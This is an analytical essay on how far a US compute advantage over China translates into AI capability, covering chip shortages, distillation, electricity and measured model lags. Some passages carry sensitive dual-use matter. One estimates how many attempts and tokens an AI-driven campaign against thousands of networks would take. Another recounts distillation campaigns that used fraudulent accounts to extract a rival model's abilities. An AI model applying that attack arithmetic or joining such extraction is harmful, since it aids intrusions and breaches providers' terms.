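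Other causes could explain part of this. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes developers who want a better return after a long price war, and memory has become more expensive worldwide. Zhipu's figures are the hardest to explain without some kind of shortage, because demand grew so fast despite the higher price. DeepSeek, by contrast, cut the price of V4 Pro to a quarter of its original level in May. But a month later it announced that daytime peak prices would be twice the normal rate, which would make sense if it had enough chips at night but too few during the day. Users also met limits on Kimi K3, and access was still spotty when thezvi reviewed it in *On Kimi K3* shortly after its launch.

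Many Chinese chips are idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports a shortage of advanced capacity while older and weaker chips sit partly unused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* gives a similar account from November 2026, in which an executive at Tencent's cloud business says demand is growing three times faster than supply. Both accounts fit ChinaTalk's guess that only a fifth of the country's chips are working at any moment. A count of H100-equivalents therefore overstates how many users China can serve today, though better software could recover some of the unused capacity without new chips.

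Li's article in the Global Times claims that the Sugon 8000 cluster could cover 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens, which implies that roughly one to two million chips of that kind could serve the whole country. The article doesn't explain its calculation, but the result is compatible with the estimate for Doubao, since ByteDance has a little over 40 per cent of the Chinese market for models sold as a cloud service. The cluster's share will fall as demand grows.

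Chinese companies are unlikely to close the compute gap soon by spending more. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the country's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of American investment, even though it expects Chinese spending to double in 2026.

### Which government uses need a lot of compute

Extra chips would help armies and intelligence agencies much more in tasks where additional computation keeps improving the result after the model has been trained.

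| Use | What more compute adds | Value of a three-to-one lead with equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Searching software for flaws | More programs searched, and more attempts on each | High while there is more to search |
| Simulating weapons or battles | More cases and finer detail | High, with diminishing returns |
| Reading intercepted messages | A larger share of them read | High until the agency can read them all |
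| Running agents for research or planning | More agents at once | High if there is useful work for them |
| Coordinating a drone swarm | Little, except for more swarms | Low |
| Recognising objects on a drone | Almost nothing, because a small chip on board does the work | Very low |

Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that a government could field a new capability of this sort within weeks. That is a reason to care about which side gets the model first. Once both sides have it, having more chips in data centres does little to improve either side's drones.

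Software flaws are the best documented case at the other end. Anthropic says the makers of Firefox used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Attackers can search for flaws in the same way, and they can try again when an attempt fails. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests in which British and American government evaluators had models attack a simulated company network with no active defence. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, while the strongest American model succeeded in six or seven. If attempts are independent, K3 would need 22 for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the American model would need three. Ten attempts are too few for precise odds, but K3 would need roughly seven times as many runs to make up for being the weaker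 model.

A state could supply the compute for that. For 10,000 such networks, 22 attempts each would take up to 22 trillion tokens, or about five to seven days on DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips at Cunningham's rates. K3 is larger than DeepSeek's model and would take longer, but the job would still need only a small part of China's compute. A three-to-one lead therefore gives the leader little protection against a single campaign that the follower prioritises. It matters more for defence, where companies and agencies have to search everything they depend on, and for work spread across a whole economy.

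More attempts also don't help with tasks that a model can't do. In another test from the same evaluation, K3 never gained full control of the target through any of 41 known flaws in Chrome, while the leading American models did so with 20. For this kind of reason, Anthropic ranks the intelligence of models above their adoption, nearly the reverse of Heim's order.

### Whether chips are what limits use

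Extra chips are worth little if companies and ministries don't know what to do with them. A country that puts only a third of its compute to useful work gets no more from three units than a rival gets from one unit used fully. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the important question is who can get the most use out of the models. If Chinese factories could automate with AI agents and American ones were not allowed to, Chinese companies would pay more for compute, and suppliers would sell it to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that America leads in compute and models but says China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure.

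The essay's market argument applies less well when governments restrict who may buy the chips, as the US government does. Its broader point about skills and institutions is stronger. Even at Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and few ministries or factories are better prepared to check the work of thousands of agents.

Heim could reply that his claim was conditional. He wrote that the advantage would matter "if leveraged strategically", and he urged Washington to spread AI through the economy. He could also point out that developers can use spare chips for their own experiments without waiting for the rest of society to learn to use AI. Evidence from China in 2026 also supports him. Customers there wanted more than companies could serve, even at much higher prices, so the supply of chips was already limiting use, though other factors may have limited it too.

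That reply depends on the shortage lasting. Hu Jian, a co-founder of the Chinese company SiliconFlow, told Caixin that token prices would inevitably fall, starting when domestic chips became better and more plentiful. If China then had enough compute for most of the work its companies could organise, a rival with three times as much would benefit from the extra compute mainly in research and in the few state tasks that can use almost any number of chips.

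## The view that know-how, energy and adoption can offset a compute deficit

Chips are only one of the inputs a developer needs, and most of the others are easier to copy. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides the inputs to a model into algorithms, data and hardware. An algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence, and researchers often take such secrets with them when they change jobs. A finished model is a file of a few terabytes. People who doubt the value of a compute lead think that enough of these secrets and models reach China to make up for many of the chips it lacks. They add that China has more electricity to spare and may be better at putting AI to use.

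Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on developers with little compute, argues that an improvement in efficiency narrows a gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than the side with more. If a new method halves the chips everyone needs for a given model, a ten-to-one lead is still ten to one. To cancel a three-to-one lead in training, the follower would have to get three times as much out of each chip as its rival. To cancel a ten-to-one lead, it would have to get ten times as much.

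### How ideas spread

Research groups can sometimes rebuild a breakthrough from very little information. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI calculates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

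Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, several other laboratories had reasoning models too. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Catching up is easier partly because developers can see from a rival's success which approach is worth pursuing, so they no longer have to spread their chips over many ideas that might all fail.

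Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate degrees. A contract can forbid them to pass on a document, but they will still remember what they have learned. Some knowledge is stolen. Toner mentions an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and a former Google employee convicted in January 2026 of taking files on the company's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

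The United States therefore probably couldn't keep an important method to itself for years. But that doesn't mean the spread of ideas favours China by close to a factor of ten. American developers also read Chinese papers, and they can examine the open models that Chinese companies publish. They have an advantage in hiring too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

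Copying also takes time and chips. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would be working on something else by then. In practice, the company must first find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could copy what their rivals had learned.

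### Distillation

A developer can also copy the skills of a rival's model without knowing how the rival produced them, through a method called distillation. The developer gives a strong model, the teacher, many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Strictly, distillation means training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output. An outside customer normally sees only the finished text, but training on that text is still useful.

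CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other ways to use a teacher model, such as having it remove errors from training data or grade the student's attempts at hard problems. The teacher runs on its owner's chips, so a Chinese laboratory that buys answers from an American model is also using some American compute.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The dispute is about developers who distil somebody else's model against the owner's wishes. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

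The most detailed public accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and had also accused Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Anthropic is an interested party, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

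Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, cited by CNAS, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into smaller models. If exchanges were equally long for all three companies, MiniMax collected 30 to 80 times that amount, while DeepSeek collected less than that amount, between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens. The February figures are therefore good evidence that MiniMax could have gained a lot from Claude, but fairly weak evidence about DeepSeek, the company that first made people doubt the export controls.

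### How much distillation explains

American officials think distillation explains most of China's progress. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks it unlikely that this is the only or even the main reason they keep up. After reviewing dozens of Chinese papers, Cheung similarly concludes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) that distillation is important to Chinese AI but not decisive.

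Toner's position seems better supported. The agencies may have seen intelligence that outsiders have not, but they cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. The advisory is also careless with dates, since it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, though OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

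CNAS, which wants Washington to act, acknowledges that the effect of distillation is hard to measure. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has what is needed to do that. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This could be because they learned from American answers, or because their developers concentrated on skills that customers pay for. Without direct evidence, CNAS argues that successful firms in a fiercely competitive market would not bother with distillation if it didn't help. This is a reasonable argument that distillation brings some benefit, but it doesn't show how much.

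Cheung cites a study, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest deliberate distillation, but the models could also have picked up such phrases from the large amount of chatbot text on the web.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In April, after a White House memo on the subject, a foreign ministry spokesman called them "baseless and a slanderous smear", according to News' *China links US ‘smear’ of AI theft to ‘technological coercion’* (2026). In September, the commerce ministry defended distillation more than it denied that it had happened. It called the practice common worldwide and said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on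 Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot has made a more specific denial, telling Chinese media that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to its architecture.

Measurements on public models give some idea of the possible gain. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, those models kept some of R1's skills much better than others.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
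|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion model did nearly as well as R1 on the easier mathematics test but scored almost a third lower in science. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given result several-fold on the science test and more than a hundredfold on MATH. The evidence is thinner for a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

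Whether distillation can offset a compute deficit depends partly on the size of the deficit. If distillation let a follower reach a given level of capability with a quarter of the compute, a ten-to-one deficit would effectively shrink to 2.5 to one, and a three-to-one deficit would disappear, at least for the purpose of catching up.

But a model trained only to imitate another will not surpass it, and distillation saves compute only while the follower has access to the leader's models. American companies can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers, and many already hide the steps of a model's reasoning. To surpass the leader's models, the follower needs a strong base model and reinforcement learning on its own chips. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips. Still, a follower that has caught up through distillation is better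 placed to pass the leader with a discovery of its own, so distillation may indirectly help it win.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some indication of how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation and on compute rented abroad. A Reuters report carried by the Business Times, based on unnamed sources, said that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. It also said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its rented compute abroad, and that capacity inside China could not fill the gap. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the safeguards to hurt sooner because they affect the refinement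 of existing models, while the loss of rented compute affects the large training runs behind each new generation. If these accounts are right, distillation has supplemented Chinese compute but has been a poor substitute for it.

### Whether scarcity makes developers efficient

A laboratory that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of the ones it has. DeepSeek is the standard example. One of its inventions, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so a chip can serve more users with the same memory. Another, group relative policy optimisation, simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the second model that many methods train to estimate how well the first should do on a problem. Instead, the first model answers the same problem several times and the method compares the answers, which saves the compute the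 second model would have used.

Epoch AI sees another advantage in having less compute. A risky new method costs less to try when the training run is small, so a company with few chips may try one where a company with more chips would stick to methods it knows.

DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of about $6 million is misleading because it leaves out experiments, staff and failed attempts. Abiri contrasts it with roughly $100 million for DeepSeek's American competitors, but concedes that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher.

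There are also good reasons to think that developers with more compute gain more efficiency. Finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips, and some of the best methods work better in bigger models. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, saves more compute as training runs grow, so the developers with the most chips benefited most. Major advances have also come from companies with ample chips. Google developed the Transformer, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models and much of the work on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more training.

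DeepSeek also published both of its inventions, so any American laboratory could adopt them. A company could keep such methods secret, but it would lose the goodwill and outside help that open publication has brought Chinese developers. GLM-5.4, Z.ai's stopgap release in November, may be a more recent example of saving compute. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, American developers will want to learn how the design works, and they have more chips to test it with.

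### The attack on the durable lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses these channels to argue against politicians and companies who want to postpone AI regulation until the United States has beaten China. Their plan makes sense only if a period of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, which he calls the durable lead assumption. Defenders of this assumption point to the cost of giant data centres, the controls on chips, and the difficulty customers would have switching platforms.

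His main evidence against it is the shrinking gap in test scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on MATH fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China, and nearly 12 times as much private investment in AI in 2024, but the gaps still narrowed. He attributes this to falling costs, open models, leaks and the movement of researchers.

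These numbers are weaker evidence against the value of a compute lead than they appear. A gap in test scores has to shrink as both sides approach full marks, and R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, so no model could score much higher. On harder tests in late 2025 and 2026, the two countries' models were still several months of progress apart by most estimates. The figures also stop in February 2025, at the height of the excitement about DeepSeek.

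Abiri shows quite convincingly that no single capability stays exclusive for long, but a leader can lose every one of its advantages within a year and still be ahead if it keeps producing new ones. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Latecomers could then afford it, but GPT-3 was no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI suspects that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has. If that is right, the lead will last as long as the compute ratio does.

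Abiri could accept most of this, because he grants that the leader may be ahead by some months at any given time. He mainly disputes the belief that a country can win first and deal with safety later. A country that has to renew its lead every few months never gets the pause in which it was supposed to catch up on regulation.

### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity is large and does not depend on copying anyone. In 2024 it added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to official statistics, while the United States added about 50. Most of the Chinese additions were solar panels and wind turbines, which run at full power only part of the time, so the gap in actual electricity is smaller. Even so, China added several times as much as the United States.

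But data centres can use only as much power as their chips draw, and China runs out of chips long before it runs out of electricity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which would need a little under two gigawatts at the ratio of compute to power at Huawei's Horinger site. ChinaTalk thought China could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total in the spring, which would need about six gigawatts even if every chip were as inefficient as Huawei's. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so it can supply that without much trouble.

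Plentiful power makes weak chips more tolerable. Horinger uses nearly twice as much electricity per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025. An American operator with a fixed grid connection would lose nearly half its computing capacity by switching to such chips, while a Chinese operator can ask for a bigger connection. Extra power helps China use Huawei's chips but does not increase Huawei's output.

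In the United States, the limits set by chip supply and power are much closer together. If the country received 18 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, they would need about 20 gigawatts at the ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's existing data centres, or somewhat less with the newest chips. That is a large part of the power capacity the country adds in a year, and the rest of the economy needs power too. CNAS has argued that chip production is currently the tighter limit on new compute. If chip production increases, grid connections and power plants could become the tighter limit.

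A power shortage in the United States could shrink its lead considerably. Suppose again that the United States has ten units of compute and adds 15, while China has one and adds five. With enough electricity, the United States ends the year with a lead of a little over four to one. If American companies can switch on only half of their new chips, the lead is 17.5 to six, or just under three to one. This case is unfavourable to the United States, because the companies would probably build their own gas turbines or put the chips in other countries rather than leave them idle. Still, slow American construction seems more likely to bring the ratio to three to one than fast Chinese chipmaking.

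### Adoption and what China wants from AI

Chan thinks Beijing mainly aims to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match human experts in almost every field. Much of the American debate assumes that both countries are racing towards AGI. If Chan is right, a ratio of training compute measures progress in a race that the Chinese government is not mainly trying to win.

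Official documents give him considerable support. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, the state's headline, which Abiri cites, stressed self-reliance and a focus on applications. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published that August sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It is unclear how anyone will measure adoption.

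Distillation suits these aims better than it suits a race to the frontier. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and government documents. The review found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper to use in manufacturing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated work out of one expensive query. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and a small Chinese model trained on the solution can then handle similar problems at little cost. A factory can use such a model to sort faulty parts even if the model has lost most of its scientific knowledge. For such uses, a country with a third of its rival's compute, or even a tenth, may have enough.

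The extent of adoption is harder to establish. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, more than a third of the population, but the centre answers to a government that has made adoption a target. ByteDance's figures for token use may also be biased, because the company sells tokens. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but Epoch AI warns against reading much into this because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. None of these figures measures whether AI helps factories make more or better goods.

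Wide adoption also uses compute, which Chinese companies already seemed to be short of in 2026. Small distilled models ease the shortage for routine tasks but help much less with agents that work for hours on varied problems.

Beijing's aims may also be changing. Epoch AI sees signs in the most recent Five-Year Plan that China is moving towards a serious push for AGI. Whatever the government wants, several Chinese companies are competing at the frontier. Z.ai is training a model with three trillion parameters, which it would not need for industrial tasks such as sorting faulty parts, and Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe.

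## How many months of lead a ratio buys

A developer with less compute can usually match a rival's model eventually. How long that takes depends on their compute ratio and how fast both sides are improving.

### From a ratio to months

The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes that gain as reaching the same capability with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training techniques. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 21 trillion trillion operations. Two years later DeepSeek released an updated V3, which took about 3.4 trillion trillion operations to train, a sixth as many, and scored almost 11 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. DeepSeek therefore got more than six times as much out of each operation as OpenAI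 had.

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both use the same algorithms, and each side's effective compute grows g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown R-fold. Solving for the time this takes gives:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the hardware used for training grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, g is 15. Effective compute then grows by about a quarter every month and triples in just under five months, so a three-to-one ratio equals a lead of about five months.

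| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at 3 to one | Lag at 10 to one | Lag at 16 to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8.2 months | 17.2 months | 20.7 months |
| 15-fold | 4.9 months | 10.2 months | 12.3 months |
| 30-fold | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | 9.8 months |

Growth would fall to fivefold if hardware grew only 1.7 times a year and software progress stayed at threefold. It would rise to thirtyfold if software progress doubled to sixfold.

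A ten-to-one compute ratio gives only about twice as many months of lead as a three-to-one ratio. At 15-fold growth, each doubling of the ratio adds about three months, whether it goes from two to four or from eight to 16. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same logic to argue that the United States could restrict its developers without losing its lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so American laboratories could give up a large share of theirs and lose less of their lead than people expect. By the formula, giving up half would shorten it by about three months.

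### How fast software improves

The growth rate is the least certain number in the formula. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute a task needs to halve: 8, 6 and 7.5 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of roughly three to four times a year. But the article argues that the estimates agree only by accident. It describes the two for training as misleading, and the third is for the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen largely because of distillation.

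Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows how much they can vary. For each level of capability, its author identified the models that had reached it with the least training compute up to that time, and fitted a line to them. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 60-fold algorithmic gain a year, although the author chose the weights by judgement. With hardware growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 300-fold a year, and a three-to-one lead would be worth little more than two months.

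The 60-fold figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The frontier probably advances much more slowly, because the leader has nobody to copy. A reasonable central estimate is 15-fold growth in effective compute.

### What else the formula takes for granted

The formula also assumes that both sides' compute grows equally fast. If China's grows faster, the ratio falls and the lag shrinks. The lag also shrinks if the follower puts a larger share of its chips into one project than the leader does. It grows if the follower's chips deliver a smaller share of their rated performance in training than the leader's, as Huawei's do.

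This calculation also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the follower gets every improvement six months late, its algorithms are about 1.7 times less efficient. A three-to-one lead in chips then becomes a 5.2-to-one lead in effective compute, and the lag grows from 4.9 months to 7.3. Methods that work better at larger scale would also lengthen the lag, and Epoch AI thinks a few of them may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

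A follower that waits can also buy other inputs for less and spend the savings elsewhere. According to ChinaTalk, frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest data sets and for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and the sellers often offer them more widely months later at much lower prices.

Distillation probably shortens the lag most. If it cuts the compute needed to reach an existing level by a factor of four, a ten-to-one lead is worth four months instead of ten. At three to one the formula gives a negative number, meaning compute no longer limits the follower. The follower still has to wait for the leader's model to exist, collect its answers and train on them. If that takes three months, a ten-to-one lead is worth only about a month more than a three-to-one lead.

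### Why the months shrink when progress speeds up

A fixed compute ratio gives the leader a fixed advantage in effective compute, but the time the follower needs to catch up depends on the pace of progress. If both sides progressed twice as fast, a three-to-one lead would amount to two and a half months. At ten times the pace, it would amount to 15 days. The leader's models would still be as far ahead in capability as before, because each day would bring more progress.

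This makes months a poor unit for comparing leads across periods. If progress sped up between 2023 and 2026, a seven-month lag in 2026 is a larger gap in capability than the same lag in 2023. If chips or money ran short and progress slowed, the same three-to-one lead would equal more months, though the leader's models would be no further ahead in capability.

The calculation would fail if only the leader sped up, because its effective compute would grow faster than the follower's and the lead would widen, as people who expect compounding predict.

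### The measured lag

Chinese models trail American ones on nearly every careful comparison, but the estimates run from one month to 14.

| Measurement | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | First half of 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
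| CAISI | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, its own figures | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, by way of NDTV | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| US and UK governments, by way of CFR | Summer 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber tasks | About 6 months |
| Preliminary estimate on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3, general capability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
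| Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3, mostly agent and coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, by way of Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's seven-month average covers the longest period. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese score on the index and find the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

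The four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. But the average gap on the index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag looks short partly because American scores rise in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level American models had first passed the previous November with Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was five months behind. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly eight points higher than K2.6. American models had taken a year to gain 12 points, and at that rate the gap in scores was equivalent to about eight months.

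### One model, several lags

Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, shows how much the choice of tests matters. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that two dozen of those benchmarks covered vision or agents and none covered cyber security, biology or long documents. The Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 was less than two months behind, gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems.

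Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which put it about five months behind the American frontier. The 90 per cent range ran from 153.9 to 158.2, and the frontier had taken about four months to gain that many points, so a difference of a month or two between such estimates means very little.

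Governments test models for dangerous abilities, which developers may not have tried to improve and may not report. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire notes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A single test can be misleading even within one field. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports that Z.ai announced a score of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But nobody had independently verified the result, and Mythos was still comfortably ahead on other tests.

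The gap is smallest when measured by user preference. The 2.7 per cent gap in Stanford's AI Index is based on scores from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites the fall from 17 per cent in 2023 as evidence that American leadership has weakened.

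The trend is real, but the percentage has no clear meaning. Only the differences between Arena scores matter, so adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent without any change in users' preferences. A 39-point lead is usually read to mean users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That lead can't be converted into months, and ordinary users may not notice differences that matter on hard tasks.

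### Release dates and the time to catch up

All these comparisons date models by when companies release them. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories release their models sooner after finishing them than American ones do, so it adds about two months to the American lead. The size of this adjustment is a personal estimate, but its direction seems right.

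Most measurements also look backwards, counting the months since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A government may care more about how long its newest capability will stay exclusive. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index and that the Chinese trend would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. The backward-looking lag at the time was about five months. If both sides improved steadily at the same pace, the two figures would be equal. They differ here because Mythos Preview was a large jump and the Chinese trend line rises more slowly. The 11 months are a forecast, and a single strong Chinese release could shorten them.

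Evidence since October points to a wider gap, if anything. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware now reports a projection that the gap could grow to nine months as laboratories lose rented chips and access to distillation. The same article gives Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. These scores aren't directly comparable with K3's lag of less than two months in July, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

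### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP has made the best-known attempt to convert the compute ratio into months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP inferred a lead of about 13 months from a 16-fold American advantage and the historical relationship between compute and capability. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag Epoch AI measured.

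The formula gives nearly the same result. A 13-month lead at 16 to one implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the central case of 15. If distillation halves the lead, it must cut the compute needed fourfold, because four is the square root of 16. That fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, similarly concludes that the lag could almost double without distillation. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on much the same few experiments and the same history of compute growth.

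The 16-fold ratio is also open to doubt, and sources disagree about what it measures. ChinaTalk describes it as the compute available to top American laboratories relative to that available to Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Heffernan calls it an advantage in training compute, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it as the ratio between the two countries' total computing power. A national ratio of 16 is hard to reconcile with most national counts, which range from five to 14. A comparison of laboratories could easily give 16, but the result would depend on which laboratories IFP chose.

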